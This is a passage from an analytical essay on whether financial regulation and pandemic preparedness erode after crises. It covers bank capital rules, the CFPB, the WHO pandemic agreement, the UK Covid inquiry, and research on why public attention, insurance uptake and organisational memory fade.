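In 2023 the failure seemed likely to lead to stricter rules. Arnold & Porter's *Federal Reserve, California Department of Financial Protection and Innovation Reports on Failure* (2023), a law firm's summary, lists changes that Barr said the Fed had begun or needed to make. The most important means of tightening the rules was the "Basel III endgame", the last part of the Basel standards, which the United States had not yet adopted. It changes how banks measure their risks. That summer the Fed and other regulators proposed a version that would have raised capital requirements for the affected banks by 16 percent, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (2026).

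The banks lobbied hard against it, and in 2024 Barr outlined a compromise with a 9 percent rise for the largest banks. In March 2026, under Bowman, regulators proposed a version that would reduce big banks' requirements by about 5 percent, according to Portfolio's *Lazít a Fed* (2026). On 1 December Bowman told a congressional committee that she expected to finish the rules before the end of the year. The proposal has no deadline for compliance, according to Bautzer and Wilkes (2026) in *One thing missing from US Basel III proposal*. Better Markets is suing the Fed over alleged secret meetings about the rules between Bowman and the heads of Wall Street banks. The Fed has asked the judge to dismiss the case as premature, according to Perera (2026) in *Fed Says Better Markets' Capital Rule Bias Suit Is Premature*.

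Regulators have loosened the leverage ratio as well. In November 2025 they cut the extra leverage requirement for the largest American banks, which freed more than $200 billion of capital in their deposit-taking subsidiaries. The parent groups' requirements fell by less than 2 percent, so they can't pay most of that capital out to shareholders.

In September 2026 the Fed's board voted 6–1 to change its stress tests (Campbell 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). Each year the Fed will now ask the public to comment on the scenarios and on important changes to its models, and from 2028 it will average each bank's results over two years. The Fed expects this to halve the yearly swings in capital requirements without changing their overall level much. Barr, who cast the dissenting vote, warns in TNOnline's *BC dos EUA encerra alterações para elevar transparência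 e responsabilidade* that the test will lose credibility and become a poor guide to whether the largest banks have enough capital. This could happen if banks learn in advance which holdings will do badly in the test and adjust them to get a better result. But the reform also makes the test stricter for banks with large trading businesses, because the Fed will now test them against two market shocks a year instead of one and count the worse result.

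Changes to day-to-day supervision may matter more for the next Silicon Valley Bank. After the first findings of the new review, the Fed began sending monthly reports of unresolved concerns directly to senior officials, a sensible response to staff who were slow to escalate them. But two other bank regulators, the OCC and the FDIC, have made it harder to issue formal warnings. Under a rule in force since 2 November, their examiners must show that a bad practice could reasonably be expected to cause material financial harm, or that the bank broke the law. They can mention lesser weaknesses as "observations", which a bank doesn't have to fix, according to National Law Review's *OCC and FDIC Finalize Standards for Unsafe or Unsound Practices and MRAs* (2026). The rule doesn't bind the Fed, which supervised Silicon Valley Bank, but it gives examiners at the other two agencies who worry about being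 wrong another reason to wait.

Britain and the European Union have moved in the same direction, though more by delaying rules than by repealing them. Britain postponed its version of the Basel endgame to January 2027. It also raised the threshold at which a bank has to separate its retail business from its investment bank, from £25 billion of deposits to £35 billion. In December 2025 the Bank of England cut its benchmark for British banks' capital by one percentage point. The EU put most of the endgame into force in 2025 but twice postponed the part on trading risks, also to January 2027, because it didn't want its banks to face stricter rules than American banks.

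### The consumer bureau

Dodd-Frank funded the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau from the Fed's earnings, instead of yearly appropriations from Congress, to protect it from hostile politicians. In 2025 Congress nearly halved the maximum the bureau could draw. That November the Justice Department argued that the Fed had no "earnings" to share because its interest costs exceeded its income, and the bureau's acting director, Russell Vought, stopped asking for money. Three federal judges have since rejected this argument, according to Mondaq's *Third District Court Rejects OLC's Interpretation Of CFPB Funding Statute* (2026). In June 2026 an appeals court also blocked the administration from firing nearly two-thirds of the bureau's staff (Berry, *Appeals court sides with CFPB's union, blocks job cuts*, 2026).

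The courts have kept the bureau open, but it is much less active than it was. *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau*, a report by Congress's auditors at the GAO, found that the bureau had closed 83 percent of its ongoing examinations of companies and dropped 57 percent of its enforcement cases. It has opened one new case under its new priorities, compared with 8 to 56 a year before. Almost 40 percent of its staff left between January 2025 and July 2026, and the plan to cut 67 percent of the workforce is still in litigation.

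Examinations resumed in spring 2026, but three people told Gillison (2026, *US consumer watchdog examiners adopt lighter touch amid pressure and threats*) that more than half went through an expedited review, which used to be rare and finds at most minor lapses. The bureau also ended 16 orders against companies early, in most cases after the company had paid its penalties and compensated customers (National Law Review 2026, *CFPB's Latest Semiannual Report Highlights a Dramatic Shift*). Its leaders say they are reducing the burden on companies and respecting the limits of the law, and they want to concentrate on cases with identifiable victims. That policy is defensible on paper, but it is hard to believe that consumer finance produced only one case worth bringing in a year.

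This rollback left the law in place. Like the office of the intelligence director, the bureau still exists but does much less of its job.

### Do financial rules always weaken in good times?

In *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank* (2012), Coffee noted that securities reforms seem to pass only after crashes, a pattern that goes back to the South Sea Bubble of 1720. He thinks these are often the only reforms available, though some of his colleagues conclude that such laws are badly made and that legislators should avoid them. Ordinary investors are numerous, poorly organised and have little at stake individually, so they are at a disadvantage against a few banks with a great deal at stake. A crash makes the public angry enough to outweigh the banks for a while. Then the public loses interest while the banks keep lobbying, so regulation tightens and then loosens. Coffee calls this the "regulatory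 sine curve", and in *The Regulatory Sine Curve* (2019) he used it to explain the retreat from Dodd-Frank. In 2018 he had observed that this retreat was faster than those after earlier crises.

In *Regulatory Cycles*, Dagher (2018) looked for the same pattern in ten of the most infamous booms and busts since the eighteenth century, in England, Ireland, Spain, Sweden, Japan, South Korea and the United States. He found that governments tended to loosen rules, subsidise credit and supervise more lightly during booms, which encouraged banks to take more risk. After the crash they tightened the rules, but the new rules did not always survive the next boom. As the Senate voted on the 2018 law, Dagher placed it in this history in a column on ProMarket. Almasi, Dagher and Prato (2022), in *Regulatory Cycles*, built a model in which competent politicians loosen rules too much to show voters that they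 are competent.

Dagher's evidence has the same weakness as Balleisen and colleagues' collection of crises, because he includes only booms that ended badly. He can show that loosening often came before a crash, but not how often governments loosened rules without a crash following. Marchionne, Pisicoli and Fratianni (2021), in *Regulation, financial crises, and liberalization traps*, avoid this problem by covering 138 countries, with and without crises, from 1996 to 2017. They found that a crisis was most likely where regulation was moderately strict, and less likely where it was very light or very strict. If that is right, a country that starts with strict rules and loosens them a little raises its risk of a crisis. But the study covers only two decades, and most of its banking crises probably come from the episode around 2008, so the exact shape of this relationship is doubtful.

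Other legal scholars argue almost the opposite of Coffee. They say opponents can block a bill at so many points in the American system that crisis laws are very hard to repeal, and rules therefore pile up. Both sides are partly right about Dodd-Frank. Most of the statute survives, as these scholars predict, but Congress left much of the detail to regulators, and later regulators can change it without a vote in Congress.

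### Correcting excess, and the test of 2020

Some loosening is probably only a correction, because a law written quickly after a crisis will set some requirements too high. Compliance costs also weigh more on small banks than on large ones. Bowman argues that fixed dollar thresholds catch more banks as prices rise, even if those banks are no riskier. The Fed is working on a rule to adjust some of the thresholds every five years. Barney Frank, one of the two legislators Dodd-Frank is named after and a director of Signature Bank when it failed, also came to think that the $50 billion threshold was too low.

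This argument justifies a higher threshold, but not $250 billion. Adjusting $50 billion for inflation since 2010 gives about $75 billion, and adjusting it for growth in nominal GDP gives roughly $100 billion. Silicon Valley Bank had about $209 billion in assets when it failed.

The proposed cut in big banks' capital is much easier to defend. A 5 percent reduction would lower an 11 percent requirement to about 10.5 percent, still far more than before 2008. Capital at the largest banks was not the problem in 2023, though critics reasonably ask why regulators would cut it so soon after a run.

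Defenders of the current rules and advocates of modest loosening both point to 2020. The economy shut down, tens of millions of Americans lost their jobs, and the large banks kept lending and ended the year with higher capital ratios than they started with. But they had a lot of help. Congress spent more than $2 trillion in the first big relief law alone, and much of that money went to people and businesses that owed the banks money. The Fed bought enormous amounts of bonds, rescued money-market funds for the second time in twelve years, and limited large banks' dividends.

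In June 2020 the Fed modelled several paths for the pandemic economy without part of this help, leaving out stimulus payments and expanded unemployment benefits. In the worst of them, the large banks' combined capital ratio fell from 12 percent to 7.7 percent, and several banks came close to the legal minimum. This estimate depends on the Fed's own models and assumes that markets kept working, which they might not have done without the Fed. But the same fall from the 5.5 percent ratio of early 2009 would have left the banks with about 1 percent.

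## What has been kept from COVID-19?

COVID-19 was a much larger shock than the attacks of 2001 or the financial crisis, and it went on for years. WHO estimated that it led to about 15 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021. It was also more divisive than the attacks. Voters in many countries argued bitterly about lockdowns, masks and vaccines, and they still disagree about what went wrong. The reforms are only a few years old, and no new pandemic has tested them yet.

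DeLeo and colleagues doubted that the pandemic was a focusing event in the usual sense. To measure how much attention it attracted, they counted mentions of emerging diseases in the Congressional Record and the *New York Times* for each quarter from 1995 to 2020. A rise of one standard deviation in COVID-19 cases, about 1.7 million, was associated with roughly 70 percent more entries in the Record and over 300 percent more newspaper stories. For SARS, the equivalent figures were 16 and 32 percent. However, they had only nine months of COVID-19 data, and they read their model's coefficients directly as percentages, which normally understates large effects in this kind of model.

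Congress passed eleven COVID-19 laws between March and August 2020, but nearly all the money went to relief, testing and treatment. In one of the few signs of learning, Congress loosened the rules on small-business loans within months, after owners complained that they could spend too little of the money on overheads. The House also allowed remote hearings and proxy voting, which a commission on keeping Congress running had proposed after 9/11. Republicans ended proxy voting when they took over the House in January 2023.

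DeLeo and colleagues expected Congress to reform public health more thoroughly once the pandemic receded. They also thought that such a long crisis could create several opportunities to change policy. They were probably right, but some of those opportunities went to people who wanted governments to do less.

### International rules and money

In June 2024 governments amended the International Health Regulations, the binding international rules on reporting and responding to outbreaks. The amendments created a new level of alarm, the "pandemic emergency", and required each country to name an authority responsible for carrying out the regulations. The amendments took effect for most countries in September 2025. The United States had rejected them that July, saying they threatened American sovereignty.

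The second step was the WHO Pandemic Agreement, which the World Health Assembly adopted in May 2025. In committee, 124 countries voted for it, none voted against and 11 abstained. The agreement covers prevention, research, supply chains and the sharing of vaccines. Its text denies WHO any power to order lockdowns or vaccine mandates, powers that critics had said WHO would have.

Governments postponed the hardest part of the pandemic agreement, which is how to share viruses and the products made from them. Countries where a new virus appears are supposed to share samples and genetic sequences quickly, and in return they want a share of the vaccines and drugs that companies make from them. Under the agreement, participating manufacturers would let WHO have 20 percent of their production during a pandemic, at least half of it free. An annex has to settle which manufacturers must take part and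 on what terms. Many African and Asian governments want binding contracts for anyone who uses the material, while richer countries with large drug industries worry that this would slow research. The Assembly set May 2026 as the target for the annex and ruled that countries could not sign the agreement until the annex was adopted. The agreement isn't in force, and it will need 60 ratifications after it opens for signature.

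The money is also well short of the estimated need. In 2022 WHO and the World Bank estimated that poorer countries needed about $10.5 billion more a year from abroad to prepare for pandemics. The Pandemic Fund, which the World Bank has hosted since that year, awarded $885 million in its first two rounds of grants, about 8 percent of the estimated gap for one year.

The United States left WHO on 22 January 2026, a year after President Trump gave notice. He blamed the organisation for mishandling COVID-19, yielding to political pressure from its members and charging the United States too much. WHO had to cut its 2026–27 budget by about a fifth. In 2022, in one of the less noticed reforms of the pandemic years, its members had agreed to raise their compulsory dues in stages so that WHO would depend less on voluntary gifts, and in May 2025 they approved another 20 percent increase. Without this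 reform, WHO would have been worse off.

### Federal reforms in the United States

A December 2022 law created a White House office for pandemic preparedness and required the Senate to confirm directors of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Senators had proposed an independent inquiry modelled on the 9/11 Commission, but Congress dropped it from the final law, so the United States has never had an official account of the pandemic that both parties accept.

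The pandemic office opened in 2023, and in 2025 the Trump administration let it lose its staff without asking Congress to abolish it. The first CDC director confirmed under the new rule requiring Senate approval lost her job within a month, after a dispute over vaccine policy with the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr. Both provisions remained law but did little to protect the expertise they were meant to preserve.

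In March 2025 Kennedy's department announced that it would shrink from 82,000 employees to 62,000. It also cancelled about $11 billion in pandemic-era grants to state and local health departments, arguing that the pandemic was over. A judge blocked the cancellation in the states that sued. Much of this money had always been temporary, and it's reasonable to end emergency grants after an emergency. But health departments also used it for routine work such as tracking other diseases, so ending the grants abruptly took away capacity that nobody had planned to replace.

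The vaccine cuts are harder to defend. In May 2025 the department cancelled contracts worth about $766 million with Moderna for bird flu vaccines. In August it wound down 22 projects on mRNA vaccines, worth nearly $500 million. These vaccines give the body's cells instructions for making a piece of the virus, so manufacturers can redesign them quickly for a new virus. Kennedy said that they protect poorly against infections of the nose and throat, and he put money into vaccines made from whole killed viruses instead. He had a point, because protection against infection wore off within months as the virus mutated. But protection against severe illness lasted much longer, and in a pandemic the speed of the first doses probably matters most. Whole-virus vaccines generally take longer to adapt because manufacturers have to grow the virus.

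### State laws against emergency powers

By September 2021, at least 26 states had passed laws that permanently weakened public health powers, according to Kaiser Health News. Some let legislators cancel health orders or limited how long a governor's emergency could last. Others restricted officials' power to require masks or quarantine, or stopped employers and businesses from asking for proof of vaccination.

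Many of the voters and legislators behind these laws saw them as a lesson from the pandemic, though public health researchers often describe them as a backlash. Emergency laws had mostly been written for storms and fires, when a governor needs unusual powers for a few days or weeks. In 2020 governors renewed their emergency declarations month after month, and closed businesses, churches and schools while legislatures had little say. Some rules looked arbitrary, such as those that closed small shops while large stores selling the same goods stayed open. Many parents thought officials had kept schools closed long after it was clear that children were at low risk. In May 2021 Pennsylvania's voters narrowly approved constitutional changes that end an emergency declaration after 21 days unless the legislature extends it. Kentucky's legislature set a similar limit of 30 days.

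Britain's official inquiry reached a related conclusion. It recommended that parliament normally approve sweeping emergency regulations before they take effect, that any made without prior approval expire after about two months, and that ministers report every two months on their use of emergency powers. The UK Government (2026) agreed that such safeguards can be useful but would not commit to them, saying that ministers would decide case by case. Kentucky has adopted more of these safeguards than the British government has.

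Other state laws are much harder to justify as learning. Montana's ban on treating people differently because of their vaccination status covers all vaccines, so it extends conclusions about COVID-19 to diseases that are deadlier to children or that vaccines stop from spreading much more reliably. Under the time limits, an emergency could also lapse in the middle of an outbreak because the legislature is out of session or deadlocked, and a few weeks may matter a great deal if the next virus is more lethal.

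### Britain's inquiry and the government's answers

Britain set up a public inquiry in 2022 under a retired judge, Heather Hallett, who divided it into ten modules. Her first report, in July 2024, covered preparedness and made ten recommendations, which the UK Covid-19 Inquiry publishes alongside the replies. All four governments of the UK replied within the six months she gave them. In January 2025 the UK Government (2025) said it "broadly agrees" with her recommendations, but it effectively refused several of them.

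| What the Inquiry recommended | Government's answer | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. One ministerial committee, simpler structures | Yes | Committee running since July 2024 |
| 2. End the system in which one department leads on each risk | No, but a bigger role for the Cabinet Office | New crisis manual, April 2025 |
| 3. Risk assessment with a wider range of scenarios | Mostly yes | New risk register, January 2025 |
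| 4. One UK-wide emergency strategy | No, as all four governments called it unwieldy | Separate resilience plan (2025) and pandemic strategy (2026) |
| 5. Data systems and research ready in advance | Yes | National data centre, running since 2021 |
| 6. A pandemic exercise at least every three years | Yes to an exercise, no fixed interval | Exercise Pegasus, autumn 2025 |
| 7. Exercise findings within three months | Yes, but in up to twelve months | Pegasus report due in winter 2026 |
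| 8. Reports to parliament at least every three years | Yes, as a yearly statement | Statement in July 2025 |
| 9. "Red teams" of outsiders to challenge plans | Yes | Pilot planned for autumn 2025 |
| 10. An independent statutory body | No | Expert panels planned from April 2026 |

The Cabinet Office's *UK Government UK COVID-19 Inquiry Response* (2025), an update from July 2025, marks the first and eighth recommendations as closed. The UK Government's *UK Covid-19 Inquiry Implementation Dashboard* (2025) defines "closed" as fully implemented, which seems generous for both. Hallett wanted the prime minister or the deputy prime minister to chair the new committee, but the chair is the Chancellor of the Duchy of Lancaster, a less senior minister. She also wanted the reports to parliament to include a cost–benefit analysis of the risks, which the update doesn't mention.

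Hallett considered the independent body the most important of the ten recommendations (Markson, 2025, *Ministers sidestep ‘most important’ recommendation from first Covid Inquiry report*). The government left the question open in January 2025 and rejected a statutory body that July. Instead, it asked the UK Resilience Academy, a government training body, to convene panels of experts. An outsider will chair each panel, and the government has promised to publish the panels' conclusions and its response, except for anything classified. The panels could do much of the same work, but a future minister could stop them without asking parliament. A statutory body would be harder to abolish, although the empty pandemic office in Washington suggests that a statute can't guarantee staff.

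The government's best evidence of action is Exercise Pegasus, a pandemic rehearsal held on three days in September and October 2025. The scenario was a new enterovirus from a fictional island, according to Parallel Parliament (2025), a site that reproduces parliamentary records. Enteroviruses usually cause mild illness but can lead to meningitis or paralysis. The choice was sensible because Britain's previous pandemic strategy, from 2011, was for influenza, and rehearsing for another coronavirus would have repeated the mistake of preparing for the last disaster. Officials also tested parts of a central taskforce, including staff to liaise with Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland.

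Nobody outside government can judge yet how well the exercise went. Ministers planned a fourth phase, on recovery, for summer 2026 and promised a full report in the winter, according to Parallel Parliament (2026). The report would come more than a year after the last of the three main days, although the Inquiry had asked for one within three months. Officials also published the new strategy late, on 25 March 2026 instead of in autumn 2025. According to the UK Government's *Pandemic Preparedness Strategy* (2026), the improvements in England should be in place by 2030, and a general election has to take place before then.

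The government responded to Hallett's second report, on decision-making, on the same day. Two of the report's 19 recommendations applied only to Northern Ireland. Ministers accepted the need for formal cover if the prime minister falls ill, as Boris Johnson did in 2020, and said they had already changed the rules so that scientific advisers from the devolved governments can observe emergency meetings from the start. They also agreed to review the main emergency-powers law by March 2027. They refused to make assessments of children's rights compulsory, saying these might become a box-ticking exercise, and doubted that a single website for local restrictions would suit every emergency. They kept the option of withholding scientific advice during a crisis if they thought publishing it would do harm.

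The government announced £460 million for pandemic preparedness and health protection in its autumn 2024 budget. HEFMA's *Future pandemic preparedness stepped up in new strategy*, a trade article, puts the investment behind the new strategy at around £1 billion. Neither figure shows how much is new spending on pandemics, because health protection includes a lot of everyday work.

The Inquiry has been slow, and most of its reports have come out long after attention peaked. It published its findings on testing and contact tracing only in November 2026. But its reports give politicians a reason to return to the subject every few months, because each one needs an answer. Its follow-up questions have been less effective at this. In March 2025 Hallett wrote to all four governments about their first responses, and according to the Inquiry's log, the Scottish government replied in May 2026.

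### Norway's officials look back

Norway had few pandemic deaths by European standards, so it shows what a government may learn when there is no obvious failure to explain. Lund-Tønnesen and Christensen (2023), in *Learning from the COVID-19 Pandemic*, analysed 36 interviews that an independent commission conducted between November 2021 and February 2022. The interviewees were senior officials and politicians, including two prime ministers and six other ministers.

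The officials and politicians valued a small government committee where ministers heard directly from the health agencies, and they agreed that elected politicians should make the final decisions. Nearly everyone worried about the effects on children. The head of the education directorate said that, knowing what she knew by then, her agency would not have recommended closing schools and kindergartens in March 2020. She had also found reopening them almost harder than closing them.

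Norwegian officials drew different lessons about preparation. Civil servants wanted better plans, and the head of the public health institute said that improvised solutions often did not last. The former prime minister emphasised flexibility, because Norway had planned for influenza and faced COVID-19 instead. Both lessons are reasonable, but planning requires paying for stockpiles and staff in quiet years, while governments can easily promise flexibility without spending anything.

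The ministers and officials also liked the decision to put the justice ministry in charge of coordination so that the health ministry could concentrate on health, but the commission concluded that this arrangement had divided and weakened responsibility. People who have run a response that ended well are probably not the best judges of its weaknesses, and these ministers and officials knew the commission would publish what they said.

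The Norwegian government that took office in October 2021 began telling municipalities about new measures before announcing them to the press. Earlier in the pandemic, local officials had often learned about new rules from press conferences, and the national rules changed more than 300 times. Lund-Tønnesen and Christensen describe changes like this as simple learning, and such changes do not show that Norway revised its larger assumptions. The interviews also took place during the pandemic, so they record what people thought they had learned and cannot show what the government still does.

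### What scientists learned and what governments still fund

Scientists had an effective test by mid-January 2020, but Britain had no system of widespread testing for months. LBC's *Covid-19 testing failures left government ‘effectively blind’ during pandemic, inquiry finds* reports Hallett's conclusion that the country could trace only a small number of cases and was soon overwhelmed. She found that the much larger system Britain eventually built was extremely effective. Britain then dismantled much of it, and in 2023 the government put up for sale a huge testing laboratory in Leamington Spa that had opened only two years earlier. Although it would make little sense to keep laboratories of that size idle for decades, the government concedes in its response to the Inquiry that surveillance programmes like those of the pandemic would have to start again, which depends on having tests for the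 new disease.

The knowledge behind mRNA vaccines is safer, because it is in scientific papers, companies and factories in many countries. Britain made a ten-year agreement with Moderna in 2022, and the company opened a plant in Oxfordshire in 2025 that could switch to making a pandemic vaccine. The American cuts therefore will not destroy the technology. They mostly remove a buyer for vaccines against diseases that may never spread. Companies have little reason to develop such vaccines on their own.

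Hospitals also learned how to run large drug trials quickly. Britain's RECOVERY trial, which randomly assigned treatments to patients during ordinary hospital care, showed within about 100 days that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, cut deaths among patients on ventilators by about a third. The government now funds dormant study plans that researchers can activate in an outbreak, and since 2025 it has required its health protection research units to work on pandemic preparedness. It also reports that 1.35 million people have joined seven large "clinical trials" through a National Health Service recruitment system. A million of them joined Our Future Health, a long-term study that follows people's health without testing a treatment, so the figure is better evidence of success in recruiting volunteers than of readiness for drug trials. Still, doctors need trials every year, so this capacity is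 more likely to last than an idle testing laboratory.

Wastewater monitoring is cheap by comparison. Infected people shed the virus into sewage, so laboratories can follow an outbreak without testing individuals. The CDC began building a national network in 2020, but the administration proposed in its 2026 budget to cut the network's funding from about $125 million a year to $25 million. England stopped its routine monitoring in 2022. The European Union instead included sewage monitoring for public health in a revised law on wastewater treatment, which came into force in January 2025. Treatment plants already have to sample sewage for pollution, so the extra work fits an existing routine. Member states have until July 2027 to write the law into their own rules.

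## Why does preparedness fade after attention moves on?

Canada's public health agency lost capacity after SARS while politicians and voters were busy with other things. Nobody campaigned to weaken it, whereas banks lobbied for years to loosen the rules written after 2008. Researchers have found similar declines in studies of elections, insurance records, coal mines and drug companies, though the causes differ.

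### Public attention

The economist Anthony Downs gave the best-known account of how public interest rises and falls. In *Up and down with ecology* (1972), he argued that Americans rarely concentrate on a domestic problem for long, even when it is important and unsolved. He called this pattern the "issue-attention cycle", and *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (1985) lists its five stages. At first, only experts worry about the problem. Then a crisis alarms the public, which becomes enthusiastic about solving it. People gradually realise what a solution would cost, and their interest declines. Finally, the issue enters what Downs, as quoted by Cahn, called "a twilight realm of lesser attention or spasmodic recurrences of interest".

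People can lose interest in a problem and still want the government to deal with it. Downs's example was pollution. Resources for the Future's *Environment an enduring concern* reviewed a decade of opinion polls and found that people had largely stopped naming pollution among the country's biggest problems but still supported protecting the environment. But general approval puts little pressure on a budget committee. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* found that governments reorganise mostly at the peak of public concern or just after it. A new agency therefore usually has to defend its first ordinary budgets while interest is falling.

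Near misses sometimes reduce attention to a danger instead of renewing it. In September 2004 Hurricane Ivan headed for New Orleans and then turned away, eleven months before Katrina flooded the city. In *Why we fail to prepare for disasters*, Harford (2020) reports that the researchers Robert Meyer and Michael Watkins think people can easily conclude from such an escape that the authorities have the danger under control.

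### What voters reward

Politicians have more reason to maintain defences if voters reward them for it. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) tested whether American voters do by comparing federal disaster spending in about 3,000 counties with the results of the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. They separated relief, such as payments to farmers who had lost their crops, from preparedness, such as flood control and emergency planning. Their model compares each county with itself over time and accounts for national swings, disaster damage and the county's previous vote.

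When relief in a county rose from $1 to $10 per person, the president's party gained about 0.77 percentage points there. An estimated $27,000 of relief won one extra vote. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect on the vote.

Voters seem to reward money that they receive personally and to ignore collective spending, both before and after a disaster. When Healy and Malhotra divided relief into payments to individuals and collective spending such as clearing debris, only the payments to individuals won votes. The delay before benefits arrive is probably not the main reason voters fail to reward preparedness, although the study's title suggests that they are short-sighted. They did not reward projects that began and finished within one presidential term, and they did not reward very large projects either. Too little preparedness money went to individuals, for example as grants for stronger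 roofs, to estimate precisely whether voters would reward it.

More disasters would not necessarily change voters' minds about preparedness spending. Route Fifty's *Why People Resist Disaster Preparedness Spending* (2021) describes a study in *Political Behavior* which found that people oppose this spending because they lack information or have misconceptions about it, not because they lack personal experience with disasters. The study examined people's stated views, which may differ from how they vote.

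If preparedness works, the lack of reward for it is expensive. Healy and Malhotra estimate that each dollar spent on preparedness prevented about $7 of damage over the next election cycle and about $15 in the long run, assuming that its value declines by 6 percent a year. These are averages, so the next project might save less than earlier ones. They are also imprecise, since the standard error of the underlying estimate is compatible with savings from under $2 to about $13 per dollar over an election cycle. Even the low end suggests that the government spent too little.

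### Households and settlements

Homeowners decide each year whether to buy or renew flood insurance, so their choices show what people do when no politician is involved. *Learning about an Infrequent Event* (Gallagher 2013) uses records of all flood insurance policies in the United States. The federal government sets the price of this insurance, and a flood does not raise it for the victims. A flood also provides little new information, because most communities have decades of flood records and public maps of the flood plain. A fully informed homeowner would therefore have little reason to change her decision after a flood.

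In communities hit by a flood between 1990 and 2007, the number of flood insurance policies per person was 9 percent higher a year later than just before the flood. It then declined steadily, and after nine years Gallagher could no longer distinguish it from its old level. The same rise and fall followed when a community flooded again. People bought about as much insurance after a less costly flood as after a more costly one. In communities that had not flooded but shared a television market with a flooded one, insurance rose by about a third as much, whether or not the two places had similar flood histories. This suggests that people were responding more to news about flooding than to evidence about their own risk.

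Gallagher can't tell how much of the decline in flood insurance comes from residents who forget and how much from newcomers who never saw the flood, because he has totals for each community rather than records for each household. Insurance fell back faster in communities with growing populations, which suggests that newcomers matter, but counties with more people moving in showed no clear difference.

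Fanta, Šálek and Sklenicka (2019), in *How long do floods throughout the millennium remain in the collective memory?*, looked for the same pattern over nine centuries. They studied 1,293 settlements in the Czech lands, where seven extreme floods struck the region around the river Vltava, and measured each new settlement's height above the nearest watercourse. In the 25 years after a flood, people founded settlements on higher ground than in the 25 years before it, but in the following 25 years they went back to roughly the old height. Fanta and colleagues conclude that the memory of a flood depends on living witnesses and fades within two generations.

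The settlement data support this conclusion less firmly than the insurance data would. The move uphill was larger in the comparison area outside the Vltava region than inside it, which is odd if memories of Vltava floods caused the move. The proportion of new settlements in flood zones did not differ significantly before and after the floods. Fanta and colleagues also acknowledge that founders may have remembered the danger and accepted it, because a village needs water every day and an extreme flood comes once in several generations. Population growth also left later founders with fewer safe sites.

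### Companies and mines

Safety gains after a disaster can fade even in organisations, which might be expected to remember better than households because they can write down what they learn. *These Lives Will Not Be Lost in Vain* (Madsen, 2009) examined American coal mines from 1983 to 2006, a sample of 20,864 mines and 938 fatal accidents. According to a summary by Madsen's university, BYU, a mine was about 85 percent less likely to have another fatal accident in the two years after one. The protection then faded and was gone about five years after the accident. A minor accident made a fatal one 7 percent less likely for one year.

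Mines also learned from accidents elsewhere, though much less. A fatal accident at one mine reduced the risk at all other American mines by about 2.5 to 3 percent. This effect grew three or four years later, probably because regulators had tightened the rules, and then tapered off.

Madsen's data could not show why mines lose what they learn from accidents, but he suspects staff turnover, which is 37 percent a year in the industry. If people left at random at that rate, only about a tenth of the miners employed at the time of an accident would remain after five years. New employees probably leave sooner than experienced ones, so the actual share would be higher.

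The figure of 85 percent may be too high. Madsen says that a mine has a fatal accident only about once in 250 years. At that rate, 938 mines would together have only seven or eight more in the following two years, so the estimate may depend on a handful of events, although mines that have had one accident are probably riskier than average. *Productivity, Safety, and Regulation in Underground Coal Mining* (Gowrisankaran, He and colleagues, 2015) studied underground mines from 2000 to 2014 and found no significant fall in severe accidents at a mine after a death there, though less serious accidents fell by 14 percent.

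Drug companies also became more cautious after serious errors. In *Organizational Oscillation Between Learning and Forgetting*, Haunschild, Polidoro and Chandler (2015) used NASA's loss of the space shuttles *Challenger* in 1986 and *Columbia* in 2003 to build a theory that organisations swing between safety and other goals. They then tested it on 146 drug companies between 1997 and 2004. According to UT Austin's *On Anniversary of Challenger Explosion, Study Examines Why Organizations Repeat Big Mistakes*, 48 of the companies had a serious error in that period, such as withdrawing an unsafe drug, failing to get a new one approved, or having to add a prominent warning to a label. Afterwards they applied for fewer patents, did more drug testing and published more articles on new clinical trials, but this caution faded over time.

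In Haunschild and colleagues' theory, companies return to risk partly because of their success, not simply because they forget. Managers can't give full attention to safety and to new products at the same time, and a few years without a serious error make safety look like the goal they can neglect. New executives, reorganisations and pressure from investors also draw attention away from safety. The measures are rough, though. More trials don't necessarily mean that managers care more about safety, because a company that fails to get a drug approved often has to run more trials before it can sell the drug.

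### Skills that nobody uses

An organisation can also lose the skills it needs without changing its goals. Argote, Beckman and Epple (1990), in *The Persistence and Transfer of Learning in Industrial Settings*, found that organisations quickly lose the knowledge they acquire through production. A summary quoted in kingcnut's Substack post *The Organisational Forgetting Curve* puts their estimate of the loss at 15 to 25 percent a month. A later study by Peter Thompson, which controlled for other factors, lowered the estimate to between 3 and 6 percent. The summary says that a shipyard which stops building would then lose half its knowledge in about a year, but that is true only at 6 percent, and at 3 percent it would take nearly two years. Benkard, in *Learning and Forgetting*, also found that aircraft producers lose experience over time, and that only some of it carries over from one generation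 of an aircraft to the next.

Some organisations hardly forget. *Learning and Knowledge Depreciation in Professional Services* followed an architectural engineering firm's projects for seven years and found virtually no loss of knowledge. Such a firm keeps designing buildings, and probably keeps its drawings and many of its experienced staff. An epidemic team in a quiet decade is more like a shipyard without orders, because its members rarely do the work they were hired for. But none of these studies measured emergency services, so they don't show how quickly such a team loses its skills.

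### Budgets

Healy and Malhotra's data show how government spending can shift away from preparedness. From 1985 to 2004, the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on disaster relief and $195 million on preparedness, while natural disasters did $16.5 billion of damage a year (all in 2008 dollars). Preparedness spending fell from $1.41 per person in the three years before the 1988 election to $0.53 in the three years before the 2004 election, while relief spending rose from $5.00 to $68.18 per person.

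A shift towards terrorism explains much of the fall in preparedness spending. The later figure leaves out a new grant programme for firefighters, most of which was related to terrorism. Including these grants raises the figure to $3.55 per person. The government was therefore spending more on preparedness overall but less on preparing for floods, earthquakes and hurricanes. FEMA officials also told the researchers that the agency had turned towards relief partly because critics had focused on its failure to help victims of Hurricane Andrew and an earlier California earthquake.

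After the attacks of 2001, Congress also paid for states and hospitals to prepare for health emergencies. The main grant to health departments fell from a little over $900 million in 2002 to about $735 million in 2023, and the hospital grant fell from roughly $515 million in 2003 to $305 million in 2023. After inflation, the health department grant lost more than half its value and the hospital grant lost nearly two-thirds, which are declines of about 3.5 and 5 percent a year. Congress added temporary emergency money for Ebola and COVID-19.

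Inflation did at least as much of this damage as budget cuts did. At 2.5 percent inflation, a flat budget loses about a fifth of its value in ten years without any legislator voting to reduce it.

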